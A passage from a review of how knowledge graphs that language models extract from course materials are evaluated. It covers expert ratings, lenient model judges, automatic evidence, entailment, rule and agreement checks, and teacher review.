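| 225 of 300 | 75% | 70% to 80% |

If 15 of 20 sampled triples are correct, the true share could be anywhere from just over half to nearly nine tenths. Even if all 20 are correct, as many as one in every six or seven triples overall could be wrong. The evaluator would have to rate about 300 triples to narrow the range to about five percentage points on either side.

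The interval covers only sampling error. It assumes that the sample is random and the rater is always right. With one rater per course, nobody can tell how many marks another expert would have changed.

However, sampling error alone doesn't explain the gap between the human evaluators and the model judge. The evaluators gave full marks to 70% of the triples in each sample, while the judge's scores imply 29% for algorithms and 34% for databases, both well below the interval. This comparison assumes that the evaluators rated Qwen's graphs, but the paper doesn't state whose graphs they rated. The evaluators may have accepted triples that are true of the subject, whereas the judge was told to use only the passages it received. The contradictory definition of "part of" may also have lowered the judge's scores.

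### Five experts on two SQL courses

A later study from the same university used more raters and had both them and a model judge score the same items. *From SQL Errors to Concept Gaps* (AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that links students' mistakes in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, to concepts in a course graph. GPT-5-mini extracted the graphs from seven lectures of one course and five lectures of another course at a different university.

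An instructor and three teaching assistants rated the graph for course A, and one instructor rated the graph for course B. Each received up to 27 concepts and 23 triples from their own course. Across both courses, they rated 63.8% of triples fully correct, 28.7% somewhat correct and 7.4% invalid. For concepts, the figures were 60.9%, 34.8% and 4.3%.

These percentages are consistent with 94 ratings of triples, of which 60 were "fully correct" and seven "invalid". Four people rated the same graph for course A, so the ratings cover only about 44 different triples. A confidence interval that treated the 94 ratings as independent would be too narrow.

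Reversed edges were the most common structural fault, and experts from both courses found some. AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can identify from the lectures that two concepts are related but has more trouble determining which one students need first. One instructor questioned whether the graph needed separate "depends on" and "part of" relations. A graph excerpt in the paper shows why such ratings are hard. It makes GROUP BY a part of the "SELECT clause", although in standard SQL the two are separate clauses of a SELECT statement. Depending on how strict they are, raters could call this false or just loosely worded. The excerpt also has separate nodes for "INNER JOIN" and "InnerJoinEquiJoin".

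The paper reports that the four raters of course A agreed on 88.5% of paired judgements about whether an item was valid at all, and calls this high. But they rated only about 6% of items invalid. Two people who each picked 6% of the items at random and called them invalid would agree

$$1-2\times 0.06\times 0.94\approx 89\%$$

of the time. The raters agreed that most of the graph was acceptable, but the figure gives no sign that they agreed on *which* items were invalid.

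The paper also does not make clear whether the rated graphs came straight from the model. The platform lets an instructor edit concepts and relations before they enter the graph, and the paper describes the relations in its printed example as "finalized through instructor review". Yet the evaluation section refers to graphs "generated from" the course materials, and the discussion recommends instructor review as a remedy for reversed edges, which suggests the rated edges had not been reviewed. If they had been, the 7.4% would be the errors left after an instructor's corrections, and the model's own error rate would probably be higher.

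### How lenient model judges are

AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same concepts, triples and rating scales, without the experts' scores:

| Items | Experts (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts fully valid, course A | 54.5 | 81.5 |
| Concepts fully valid, course B | 88.5 | 100.0 |
| Concepts fully valid, both | 60.9 | 90.7 |
| Triples fully correct, course A | 62.0 | 71.4 |
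| Triples fully correct, course B | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| Triples fully correct, both | 63.8 | 67.4 |
| Concepts invalid, both | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Triples invalid, both | 7.4 | 0.0 |

The combined figures exaggerate the judge's leniency on concepts. Four of the five experts rated course A, where scores were lower, so that course makes up most of the experts' total, while the judge's total weights both courses about equally. If the two courses are also weighted equally for the experts, their share of concepts rated fully valid is 71.5%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 19, which is still large.

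The two averages for triples are close, and the judge was stricter than the instructor on course B. But similar averages do not show that the judge and the experts approved the same triples. The paper reports measuring their agreement with two kinds of correlation but gives neither result.

GPT-4o-mini never gave a concept or triple the lowest mark, zero, although the experts found invalid ones of both kinds. This matters more in practice, because a teacher using its ratings to find invalid triples would have found none. AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues propose using such a judge for a first screening, reasoning that anything a lenient judge marks down is probably bad. In this study, the screening would have had to rely on the middle mark, which GPT-4o-mini gave to about a third of the triples. The paper doesn't report whether those included the triples the experts found invalid.

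GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, older than the model that built the graphs, and the paper does not mention giving it any lecture text. Without the lectures, it could judge whether a triple is plausible for SQL in general but not whether it fits the course, and extraction models tend to produce plausible triples. A current model with the relevant pages might do much better. The judge in the InstructKG study had course passages and was stricter on triples than the human evaluators, so model judges are not always lenient.

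How researchers check a model judge also affects how good it looks. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used model judges to grade research reports written by an AI system. Five people were asked whether the judge's scores on 254 criteria were reasonable, and 97.5% of the answers were yes. However, they saw each score and the judge's reasons before answering. Someone who would have given a 6 on their own might still find the judge's 8 reasonable. The SQL study avoided this problem because the experts and the model scored the items separately.

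### Ratings of what is true of the subject

Graphusion, the extraction method that Li, Chen and colleagues borrowed for their computing course, has been rated by experts on a larger scale, but its source texts were not course materials. In *Graphusion*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built a graph of natural language processing from the abstracts of 4,605 conference papers. Their system finds typical concepts for each topic and extracts triples from abstracts that mention them. A model then merges duplicate concepts, resolves conflicting relations and proposes new ones. The graph uses seven relation types, including prerequisites.

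Two experts rated 100 random triples per model from 1 (bad) to 3 (good). A concept was excellent if it could fill a slide or a lecture, or have its own Wikipedia page. GPT-4o's concepts averaged 2.92 and its relations 2.37. The experts' agreement on relations, measured by kappa, was 0.67, similar to that of annotators who label prerequisites.

A rating of 2.37 out of 3 sounds like 79%, but the lowest possible score is 1. The calculation used for InstructKG gives the approximate split, assuming the standard deviations describe individual ratings:

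| Method | Mean relation rating | Correct | Somewhat correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphusion with GPT-4o | 2.37 | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| The same without the merging step | 2.08 | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| GraphRAG, a rival system | 2.09 | 29% | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-4o asked directly, without abstracts | 2.28 | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| Graphusion with Llama 3 70B | 1.82 | 25% | 31% | 43% |

More than a fifth of the relations from the best version were therefore incorrect. The second and third rows have about the same average rating, but GraphRAG had far fewer incorrect relations than Graphusion without merging and many more that were only roughly right. Yang, Gao and colleagues observed that GraphRAG often defaulted to one relation in uncertain cases, and 40 of its 100 relations were "part of".

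GPT-4o did almost as well without the abstracts, when it received two concepts and named the relation between them from background knowledge. Its rating was 0.09 below Graphusion's, a difference well within chance for samples of 100. Under their guidelines, the experts judged whether a relation was logically accurate, not whether any abstract supported it. The ratings can therefore help detect false triples but not unsupported ones, and a model that ignored its source text could still do well.

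The paper's examples of poor output include the concepts "annotated data" and "model generated summary", and a triple in which word embeddings are part of computer science. That triple is hard to call false, but it skips so many levels between the two that it would be useless in a study plan.

In *Beyond Static Question Banks*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked a different kind of link, between exercises and concepts. Their system, Auto-HKG, used a 7-billion-parameter model to build a graph from 1,007 exercises in high-school mathematics textbooks. They reviewed 50 random exercises by hand and found that the model had assigned 45 to appropriate concepts (90%, with an interval of 79% to 96%). They also report 75% accuracy for the broadest categories, but their counts are inconsistent. They mention five categories, then describe three as correct and "the remaining" one as wrong.

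They report no check of the prerequisite edges, although their system uses these edges to choose exercises for struggling students. The 90% does not apply to prerequisites. The text of an exercise on the quadratic formula is strong evidence that the exercise belongs under quadratic equations, but it rarely mentions what a student should learn first, so the model has to infer the prerequisite from background knowledge.

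### Why rates outside education look so different

Some audits outside education report far fewer errors. DualGraph, the report-writing system from Shi and colleagues, searches the web and stores what it finds as a graph. They analysed all 6,014 triples that it extracted in the first round of work on 100 research questions and found that 2.4% were "anomalous":

| Fault | Share of triples |
|---|---|
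| Related to the evidence but not directly stated in it | 1.48% |
| No grounding in the evidence | 0.65% |
| Direction or meaning distorted | 0.27% |

The sample is large enough to keep sampling error small, with an interval of about 2.0% to 2.8%. But the paper does not say whether people or a model did the audit. If a model did it and was as lenient as GPT-4o-mini, the true rate could be much higher.

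The result also depends on how an error is defined. Shi and colleagues count only the 0.65% as hallucinations. If every unsupported triple counted as one, some or all of the middle group of 1.48% would be included, and the rate could reach 2.13%. A dependency that a slide only hints at, such as the one between merge sort and recursion, could fall into that middle group.

DualGraph's task was probably also easier, because it can use any wording for a relation and so can copy the verb from a web page. A course extractor has to turn a page of notes into "depends on" or "part of" and choose a direction, often when the page states neither. DualGraph also got the direction wrong when a source described cause and effect. In one case, it recorded that misrepresentation in the media worsens legal barriers for transgender people, but evidence it found later indicated that the causality ran the other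 way.

*Knowledge Graphs Generation from Cultural Heritage Texts* (2025) uses the same overall method to extract metadata and scholars' hypotheses from Wikipedia articles about scholarly debates. It reports F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99 for the metadata but only 0.65 to 0.75 for the hypotheses. Prerequisites are more like the hypotheses, because a reader has to interpret the text to find them.

The choice of model also matters. DualGraph ran on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whereas InstructKG got its best results from a much smaller open model. Since the two studies also differ in task, source and definition of an error, it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the model.

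*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) also reports a low rate of confirmed hallucinations, 0.97% of 3,904 items extracted from 100 scientific papers, but its checking method could have missed some. A model judge compared each item with its source paper, and experts reviewed only the items the judge had flagged. The experts could therefore remove false alarms but could not find hallucinations the judge had missed. If the judge caught half of the hallucinations, the true rate would be about 1.9%, and if it caught a fifth, the rate would be nearly 5%.

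Requiring two annotators to agree lowers the measured precision, because an edge that only one of them accepts counts as wrong. *Viveka-Insight* (2026) reports a precision of 0.60 by the strict consensus of two annotators for a graph of the writings of the Indian religious teacher Swami Vivekananda. Software created the graph's edges from similar names and shared paragraphs, so this figure measures a looser kind of link than a prerequisite.

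PhilKG, a graph of more than 100,000 edges that language models helped extract from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, is at the other extreme. *Darshana Graph* (Bose, 2026) reports that an independent review found only 48.5% of PhilKG's extracted citations accurate. The output also included impossible dates and a reference to a model that does not exist. The 48.5% figure applies only to citations, where a wrong year or author can make an otherwise correct entry inaccurate, so it does not mean that half of PhilKG's relations between philosophical ideas are wrong.

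Bose responded to these problems with a stricter design for a graph of Indian philosophy. The model had to choose from 13 relation types and quote its evidence, and software rejected any other label, though a permitted label could still be wrong. Of the 28,322 edges, 12,893 were labeled "is a qualified aspect of", which Bose suspects the model used whenever it was unsure. A course graph limited to "depends on" and "part of" gives a model even fewer options when neither clearly fits, unless it can also answer that there is no relation. Bose did not measure precision on a random sample, so the design's error rate is unknown.

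### Omissions that raters never see

Rating extracted triples measures precision. The sample comes only from what the model returned, so even a large sample cannot include relations the model missed.

In the opening merge sort example, the model returned nine triples, six of them correct. If it had returned only those six, every rater would have given the graph full marks, and its precision would have risen from 0.67 to 1. Recall would still have been 0.60, with four of the five prerequisites missing. By this measure, a cautious model that returns only the most obvious relations looks better than one that finds most of the course but makes some mistakes.

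This may have distorted the InstructKG ablations. InstructKG groups similar chunks to find relations between concepts that never appear on the same page, so grouping should mainly reduce omissions. Such relations are also harder to judge, and adding them can lower the average score even if many are correct. Across the three models and three courses, removing the grouping raised the relation score in eight of nine comparisons. AlRabah and colleagues conclude that how much grouping helps depends on the course, but their measure could detect only a loss of precision. They don't report how many edges each version returned, which would have shown whether grouping made the graph larger.

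Experts can notice a gap if they look at the whole graph. Both instructors in the SQL study said the graph largely matched their own mental model of the course. An instructor would probably notice if joins were missing, but one missing edge among dozens is much harder to spot. A more reliable method is to have the instructor list some of the course's prerequisites before opening the graph, then count how many of them the graph contains. A list of 20 prerequisites would give the same wide margin of error as a rating of 20 triples, but it would measure recall.

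## Automatic checks and how well they catch errors

Experts can rate only a small part of a large graph, but software can test every triple. Most automatic checks work by removing triples, so they can reduce hallucinations but cannot recover facts the model missed. They compare each triple with a quotation from the source, the meaning of a passage, a set of rules, or the output of other models.

The edge from merge sort to recursion shows how these checks differ. Suppose the lecture notes contain the sentence "Before you study merge sort, you need arrays and recursion", while a slide has only "split, sort each half, merge". The notes state the dependency, and the slide merely implies it. A simple version of each check should give these results:

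| Check | Right edge, stated in the notes | Reversed edge, citing the same sentence | Right edge, implied by the slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the quotation occurs in the source | keeps | keeps | keeps |
| Entailment: the passage implies the triple | keeps | drops | usually drops |
| Rules: permitted relation, no loops | keeps | usually keeps | keeps |
| Agreement: several models return the triple | usually keeps | usually drops | varies |

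### Evidence checks

In an evidence check, the model must return a quotation with each triple. Software searches the source for the quotation and drops the triple if it finds no match. This should catch a triple such as (pivot, part of, merge sort) if the notes never mention pivots and the model invents a sentence to support it. But the sentence from the notes contains both "merge sort" and "recursion", so the check would accept it as evidence for the edge in either direction.

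Al Farib and colleagues ran a check on their lecture videos with a minimum confidence of 0.55. It kept 88% of the 1,155 concept mentions and 78% of the 400 relations. After merging, 172 concepts and 282 relations remained.

The study had no annotated reference and did not show that the 133 concept mentions and 88 relations dropped by the check were wrong. The paper also does not separate items with a missing quotation from those with an invalid relation type or low confidence. Some of the dropped items may have been right. A quotation from a slide had to match the text produced by the recognition software, so a valid triple could fail if the software misread a word and the model corrected it in the quotation.

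The confidence cut-off probably did little to catch errors. The model supplies its own confidence scores, and the averages for the 15 most frequent concepts all lie between 0.82 and 0.87. These averages cover only mentions that passed, but nothing in them suggests that the model gave doubtful items low scores. Al Farib and colleagues plan to annotate whether each quotation supports its triple and to compare their system with one that does not ask for evidence. That comparison would show whether asking for quotations makes the model add less unsupported material in the first place.

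A stricter check also looks at what the quotation contains. The second of the three filters that Tiwari and colleagues use gives each quotation a score:

$$E=0.40\,m_{\text{all}}+0.25\,m_{\text{first}}+0.25\,m_{\text{second}}+0.10\,J$$

Here $m_{\text{first}}$ and $m_{\text{second}}$ are 1 if the quotation contains the first or second concept and 0 otherwise. The term $m_{\text{all}}$ is 1 only if the quotation contains both concepts and the relation, and $J$ is the overlap between the quotation and the whole text. The passing score for a triple is 0.9.

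Without the name of the relation, the score cannot exceed 0.60. The sentence in the lecture notes uses "you need" instead of "depends on", so the correct edge fails this filter even though it is in the notes. If the notes contained "merge sort depends on recursion", both the correct edge and its reverse would pass. A triple that fails this filter can still pass one of the other two. Tiwari and colleagues included the overlap term $J$ to penalise long quotations, but $J$ increases as a quotation gets longer, so it rewards them. The mistake has no effect at this threshold, because the other three terms already add up to 0.90.

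Quotations can also help people check a model's output without any automatic deletion. Bose and Thomas had a model label about 1,800 exam questions with the skills they require and justify each label with words from the question. A reviewer can then look up the reason for a low-confidence label.

### Entailment checks

An entailment check tests meaning by turning the triple into a sentence, such as "merge sort depends on recursion", and using a model to estimate the probability that the sentence follows from a passage. These models are usually much smaller than current language models, and developers train them on sentence pairs that people have labelled.

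*PERSEUS* (Dalal and McGinty, 2026) describes a system that checks triples extracted by Llama 3 8B. For each triple, the system retrieves the three most relevant sentences from the source. If one of them contains both concepts, the system accepts the triple with a confidence of 0.95. Otherwise, it runs an entailment model on each sentence and accepts the triple if the probability is above 0.7. If a sentence scores too low, the system adds the retrieved sentence before it and tries again.

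They tested this on CaRB, a general benchmark for extracting facts from sentences:

| Result | Llama 3 alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triples | 2,232 | 1,722 |
| Incorrect triples | 1,229 | 558 |
| Reference triples missed | 777 | 1,287 |
| Precision | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Recall | 74.2% | 57.2% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The check cut false positives by 54.6% and raised precision by 11 points, but the output shrank by 1,181 triples, of which 510 (43%) were correct. Dalal and McGinty consider this a good trade-off where reliability matters more than coverage, but it may be a bad one for a study planner that already lacks many prerequisites.

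Two details make the result harder to interpret. The version with the check found 151 reference triples that Llama 3 alone had missed. A filter can only remove triples, so the two versions must have differed in some other way, perhaps because the model ran twice or because the scoring program matched the triples differently. Dalal and McGinty also support the gain in precision with a significance test that compares which reference triples each version found. That comparison measures recall, so the test confirms the loss of recall, not the gain in precision. With thousands of triples, the gain in precision is still far too large to be chance.

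For course graphs, the more serious problem is that the shortcut for sentences containing both concepts ignores the relation and its direction. PERSEUS would therefore accept both the right edge and its reverse from the sentence in the lecture notes. The entailment model cannot correct this, because the system keeps the higher of the two confidences. The shortcut would also accept (insertion sort, depends on, recursion) from "Insertion sort does not require recursion". Dalal and McGinty acknowledge that it can accept unrelated pairs, and they plan to add an analysis of sentence structure. They have not yet measured how much each step contributes, so it is unclear how many of the 558 remaining errors came through the shortcut.

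Without the shortcut, an entailment model should accept the correct edge from the notes and reject its reverse. But it would probably reject the correct edge from the slide, because "sort each half" does not mention recursion. Entailment checks work well for facts stated in a sentence, but they tend to remove the many prerequisites that lecturers leave unstated. Evidence spread over several lectures causes the same problem, because PERSEUS compares a triple with at most two sentences at a time.

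A developer could lower the threshold or replace the entailment model with a large language model whose background knowledge includes the fact that merge sort is recursive. But that knowledge may also lead the model to accept true but unsupported triples, such as the one about quick sort.

The wording of the test sentence also affects how many edges are kept. "Merge sort calls itself on each half" is good evidence that merge sort uses recursion, but weaker evidence that a student must learn recursion first. A developer who tests "merge sort depends on recursion" will therefore keep more edges than one who tests "students must learn recursion before merge sort".

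*GraphEval* (Sansford, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used an entailment model to find hallucinations in news summaries. Claude 2 turned each summary into triples, and the entailment model compared each triple with the original article. If the model gave any triple more than a 50% chance of being unsupported, the whole summary counted as inconsistent.

Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones caught. Guessing scores 50%. Checking each triple separately instead of the whole summary raised balanced accuracy by an average of 6.2 points across three entailment models and three datasets. The gain reached 11 points on one set of longer summaries, but accuracy changed little on summaries that averaged 18 words. This suggests giving an entailment model one triple at a time. The best combination still scored only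 78% to 80%, so it misjudged about a fifth of summaries when both kinds count equally.

These scores measure whether the system flagged the right summaries, not whether it flagged the right triple within a summary, which a teacher correcting a graph would need to know. Sansford and colleagues also asked Claude 2 to correct the flagged triples using the article. After this, 54% to 70% of the flagged summaries passed, depending on the dataset and the entailment model. But the same system did the flagging and the rechecking, so an error it could not detect would count as corrected. Sansford and colleagues call these "believed" corrections and recommend a manual assessment.

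### Rule checks

A rule check tests a triple or a whole graph against fixed conditions. The simplest condition is that every relation must be of a permitted type. This would remove (merge sort, is faster than, insertion sort) from a graph limited to "depends on" and "part of", but it would miss a wrong triple that uses either of those relations.

Type constraints limit what a relation can connect. In a graph of biographies, "born in" must lead from a person to a place, so a reversed edge from Ulm to Albert Einstein fails the check. A prerequisite relation connects two concepts, so type constraints cannot catch a reversed one.

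*SAC-KG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) combined several rules to build a graph about rice from books, web pages and genealogical records. Its verifier first checks that the model has returned at least three triples for a concept. It then looks for format errors, including triples that link a concept to itself. Finally, it applies rules from a collection of more than 7,000, such as the rule that people are born before they die. If only a few triples fail, the verifier deletes them. If many fail, it prompts the model again with the type of error.

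The graph grows level by level, with concepts from one level becoming the starting points for the next. Chen and colleagues removed the verifier to see what it contributed:

| Level | Precision without verifier (%) | Precision with verifier (%) | Correct triples per text without | Correct triples per text with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5 | 88.8 | 13.1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 77.1 | 84.6 | 8.4 | 9.9 |
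| 3 | 58.5 | 76.7 | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Unlike PERSEUS, this verifier raised precision without losing correct triples, probably because it can trigger a new answer. The 12-point gain from rules about form at the first level is surprising. The second attempt may have helped regardless of which error the verifier reported, but Chen and colleagues did not test a version that simply prompts the model again.

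GPT-4 decided which triples counted as correct. When 20 volunteers judged 100 of the texts and their triples, GPT-4 accepted about 5% more triples than they did. Together, the reported precision, recall and kappa of 0.61 imply that GPT-4 accepted nearly two fifths of the triples that the volunteers rejected. The precision figures for the triples are therefore probably somewhat too high, though GPT-4 scored both versions.

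The rule about quantity, which asks the model for more triples, needs care with course materials. The request can recover omissions when a concept has a long entry in a rice handbook, but it encourages the model to guess when a slide states only one relation.

Loop detection is the rule designed specifically for prerequisites. It can find pairs of topics that each depend on the other, as well as longer loops. Suppose merge sort depends on divide and conquer, which depends on recursion. Adding a reversed edge that makes recursion depend on merge sort closes a loop of three topics.

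The loop does not show which of the three edges is wrong. If software adds edges one by one and rejects whichever closes a loop, a reversed edge added early will stay in the graph and a correct edge added later will be rejected. Most single reversed edges close no loop, especially in a sparse graph such as the one by Medhat and colleagues, where few pairs of topics can have a second route between them.

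Teaching order gives another way to find reversed edges. In *An Integrated Approach to Analyzing Course Structure Using LLM and Prerequisite Graphs*, Hrybenko and Novotarskiy (2026) have a language model extract concepts, definitions and prerequisites, and record when the course introduces each concept. Software then searches the graph for concepts taught in the wrong order, conflicting definitions, isolated concepts and loops. If a course teaches recursion in lecture 2 and merge sort in lecture 9, a reversed edge would make recursion depend on merge sort. A check for order would flag that edge even if it didn't create a loop.

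To test their method, Hrybenko and Novotarskiy planted structural faults in MIT OpenCourseWare course material and counted how many the system found. The system's best F1 score was 0.738, higher than that of a single prompt to a language model or a method based on word frequencies. An F1 of 0.738 requires precision and recall to be at least 58% each, so the system found more than half of the planted faults. The overall score does not show whether it was better at finding loops or conflicting definitions.

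Planting faults in a course provides known errors to test against without weeks of annotation, but the original course may also contain faults. Hrybenko and Novotarskiy found that a substantial share of the apparent false positives were real problems in the course, so the measured precision understates the true precision. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than those a lecturer makes by accident.

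This experiment measured how well the system finds faults in a course, not errors in extraction. When software reports that a prerequisite comes too late, the lecturer may have taught the topics in an awkward order, or the model may have reversed the edge. Someone has to check the material to tell which. A developer could adapt the method to extraction errors by reversing 50 edges in a graph that a teacher has approved, then counting how many each check flags.

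### Agreement checks

An agreement check runs several models on the same material and keeps the triples that enough of them return. This assumes that models make different mistakes, so an error by one is unlikely to appear in the others. *LLMs build inconsistent knowledge graphs from one immune-checkpoint corpus* (Xie, Fang and Hu, 2026) tested this on 9,978 abstracts about immune checkpoints, molecules that restrain the immune system and are targets for cancer drugs. The study gave the same prompt to DeepSeek-V3 and to versions of GLM, Kimi and Qwen.

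The four graphs had little in common. Any two of them shared between 6% and 11% of their combined edges, and two thirds to three quarters of each model's edges appeared in no other graph. Together the models produced 95,981 different edges. To see whether agreement made edges more reliable, Xie and colleagues looked up those they could check in two databases of proteins and biological pathways:

| Edges kept | Number | Share of all edges | Share of checkable edges with database support |
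|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone, the best single model | | | 37.7% |
| At least two models agree | 14,404 | 15.0% | 35.8% |
| At least three agree | 4,274 | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| All four agree | 1,086 | 1.1% | 42.3% |

Requiring two or three models to agree did no better than using DeepSeek alone. Requiring all the models to agree scored higher, but the gain is uncertain because its 95% interval of 36% to 49% overlaps DeepSeek's. This stricter rule also discarded almost 99% of the edges.

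Most of the discarded triples were probably sound. Two experts judged whether the cited sentence supported each of 151 sampled triples, and both accepted 138 (91%). If that sample is typical, requiring unanimity discarded tens of thousands of supported triples to remove far fewer unsupported ones. An automatic judge would not have been a good substitute for the experts here, since DeepSeek-V3 rejected 18 of the 48 triples they accepted in the first batch.

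Database support is also not the same as correctness. A new finding may not yet be in a database, and two proteins in the same pathway can count as supported even if the edge between them points the wrong way. Xie and colleagues think unanimous edges tend to be well-known relations. Databases are most likely to contain such relations, so some of the increase to 42.3% may reflect how well known they are.

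Part of the disagreement comes from wording. Xie and colleagues counted two edges as the same only if both names and the relation matched after standardisation, and the models could choose from 13 relations. A course graph with two relation types and an agreed list of concepts should produce more overlap. Lairgi and colleagues got quite different triples when they ran one model twice on the same paragraphs, so some disagreement would occur even with a single model. Xie and colleagues ran each model only once, so their result includes both variation between models and variation between runs.

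Agreement between models removes errors only if the models make them independently. Suppose a model returns ten wrong edges, eight because of its own quirks and two because the notes would mislead any model. Requiring four models to agree will remove nearly all of the first eight but leave the other two in place. For example, a lecturer may write "we use merge sort to introduce recursion". Several models could extract an edge saying that recursion depends on merge sort, when the dependency runs the other way, and the agreement check would accept it.

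Models also learn from much of the same public text. All four may have learned that quick sort is a divide-and-conquer algorithm and include that fact in the triples they extract from notes that do not mention it. But perhaps only one model will correctly extract a lecturer's unusual choice to teach merge sort before recursion. A vote would then keep the unsupported triple and discard the faithful one.

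Using several prompts with one model takes fewer resources than using several models, but the errors are even less independent. Tiwari and colleagues tested their three prompts and three filters with versions of Llama 3 8B. On a set of sentences based on DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, the filters raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.69. Leaving out the weakest prompt and using no filters gave 0.68. On a second set, based on Wikidata, the full system scored 0.54, the same as the best single prompt without filters.

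On the second set, the filters reduced the share of triples with a hallucinated second name, one with no support in the text, from 15% to 5%. But the share with a hallucinated first name rose from 10% to 17%. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this rise to their third and most lenient filter, which accepts approximate matches between names and text to avoid losing correct triples.

### Checks for missing content

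Software needs another account of what the material contains to find an omission. The system in *Curriculum Brain* (2026) compares a model's list of concepts and skills for a chapter with those in the textbook. It also applies rules collected for that curriculum, subject and grade. If the list fails these checks, the system tries again, or hands the chapter to a person when further attempts seem unlikely to help.

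*KGCQual* (Misra, Udandarao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for omissions that does not need a human-made reference graph. Software analyses the grammar of each sentence and builds an "ideal" graph with a node for every noun phrase and an edge for every verb. It then compares the extracted triples with this graph to calculate the score, with zero being perfect. Half of the score measures missing or merged noun phrases and disconnected parts of the graph, and the other half measures missing or altered verbs.

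In one KGCQual example, a sentence gives four measurements for an asteroid, and an older extraction program puts them all into one triple. The program kept nearly all the nouns, so its noun score was 0.06 (lower is better), but it lost three of the four relations, so its verb score was 0.375. KGCQual also penalises lost negation. For a sentence stating that a company did not receive approval or secure funding, an extractor returned the opposite. The score rose from 0.19 to 0.58 when KGCQual accounted for the missing negation.

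The published results are too inconsistent to rank extraction systems. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini has the best score of the eight systems in the main comparison, 0.24, and beats the triples written by people. In a later comparison on the same dataset with the same weights, it has the worst score, 0.55. Misra and colleagues also report that better scores go with more useful graphs, where usefulness is measured by how well another program can predict missing edges. That holds overall for five older extraction programs, but on two of the three datasets better scores go with less useful graphs.

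KGCQual would catch an extractor that left arrays out of the sentence "Before you study merge sort, you need arrays and recursion". It would miss a reversed edge, because it compares nouns with nouns and verbs with verbs without checking which nouns a verb connects. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their score tests structure and not meaning. The score also misses concepts that the source text implies but doesn't name. The slide with "split, sort each half, merge" contains no noun for recursion, so a graph without that prerequisite would lose no points.

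## How teachers and experts review extracted graphs

A teacher can catch errors that get past automatic checks. For example, anyone who has taught sorting knows that an edge making recursion depend on merge sort is wrong, even if the model attaches a genuine quotation to it. But teachers have little time and make mistakes too, so the benefit of a review depends on which parts of the graph they check and how well they judge them.

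### Who checks what

*LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Completion for Curriculum and Domain Modelling* (Abu-Rasheed, Jumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the more thorough review processes. Lecturers at the University of Siegen first supplied definitions and rules for the prompt, such as what a term means in their own course. GPT-4o then extracted topics and sub-topics from slides, manuscripts and lecture transcripts, and wrote a description of each sub-topic. The lecturers had the final say on the topics, sub-topics and descriptions.

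A professor and two doctoral assistants at Siegen checked 1,197 items from two modules on embedded systems: 173 topics, 512 sub-topics and 512 descriptions. Precision ranged from 0.89 to 1, and recall for topics and sub-topics from 0.94 to 1. These scores are far above the F1 of about 0.75 that GPT-5.2 reached on concepts when Li, Chen and colleagues scored it against a list that experts wrote independently. The Siegen reviewers worked from the model's list, which makes it easy to accept a reasonable topic that they would not have listed themselves. A missing topic is also hard to notice in a list of hundreds, so the recall figures may be too high.

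The first round of extraction shows why early review by a lecturer is useful. Some recordings were of live sessions, and the model extracted concepts from students' questions and side discussions. It also extracted topics that the lecturer had only announced for a later session. Abu-Rasheed and colleagues responded by adding explicit rules to the prompt for handling each transcript. Such rules can prevent the same errors in every later lecture, whereas deleting a wrong topic fixes only that topic.

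The teachers check only a random sample of the links between similar topics in different modules, because a large graph would contain too many to check them all. The two-module graph had few such links, so the teachers could probably have checked every one.

An expert who rates a sample of 20 triples from a graph and finds five wrong can estimate the graph's error rate but can correct only those five. Most ways of validating concept maps, the diagrams of linked concepts that teachers have long used in class, also measure errors but leave most of them in place. Zhai (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models for Knowledge Representation*, reviewed 28 studies of concept maps made with language models. Researchers validated the maps with precision, recall, F1 and semantic similarity, or asked experts and learners for their opinions. Systems that involve people in building the map are just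 one of the six kinds of method that Zhai identifies. Zhai lists validity among the remaining problems and calls for classroom trials.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on what they are asked. *PersonaPath* (2026), a project on planning individual learning paths, asked paid experts two yes-or-no questions about each proposed prerequisite. The first was whether one concept provides the foundational knowledge a student needs to understand the other, and the second was whether the order matches the standard teaching order in the source textbooks. If a textbook introduces merge sort before recursion, a link that makes recursion a prerequisite for merge sort gets a yes on the first question and a no on the second. The experts also had to reject links that violate teaching norms, so they might delete a true dependency. Recording the two answers separately would be more useful, since it would distinguish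 dependencies in the subject from the order of the course.

*PersonaPath* also told its experts to reject any link that creates a loop. A person who judges one pair at a time will rarely notice a loop of three or four concepts, but software can find every such loop.

Other projects involve fewer people or describe their review only briefly. A single instructor worked with GPT-4 to build the graph that Medhat and colleagues used. AlRabah, Zhou and colleagues' SQL platform leaves corrections to an instructor. In *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 864 triples from an open algebra textbook with an "LLM-assisted, human-verified process". They use the triples to simulate students, so an incorrect triple could make a simulated student fail a question for the wrong reason. "Human-verified" might mean that an expert compared every triple with the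 textbook or that someone skimmed the list, which would miss far more errors.

### What a reviewer has time to check

Al Farib and colleagues' graph of three lectures has 172 concepts and 282 relations. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each relation needs about an hour and a half. To find missing prerequisites by brute force, the reviewer would have to consider every pair of concepts:

$$\frac{172\times 171}{2}=14{,}706$$

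At the same speed, this takes 82 hours. The gap grows with the size of the graph:

| Graph | Listed relations | Time to check them | Possible pairs | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medhat and colleagues, 54 topics | 47 | 16 minutes | 1,431 | 8 hours |
| Al Farib and colleagues, 172 concepts | 282 | 1.6 hours | 14,706 | 82 hours |
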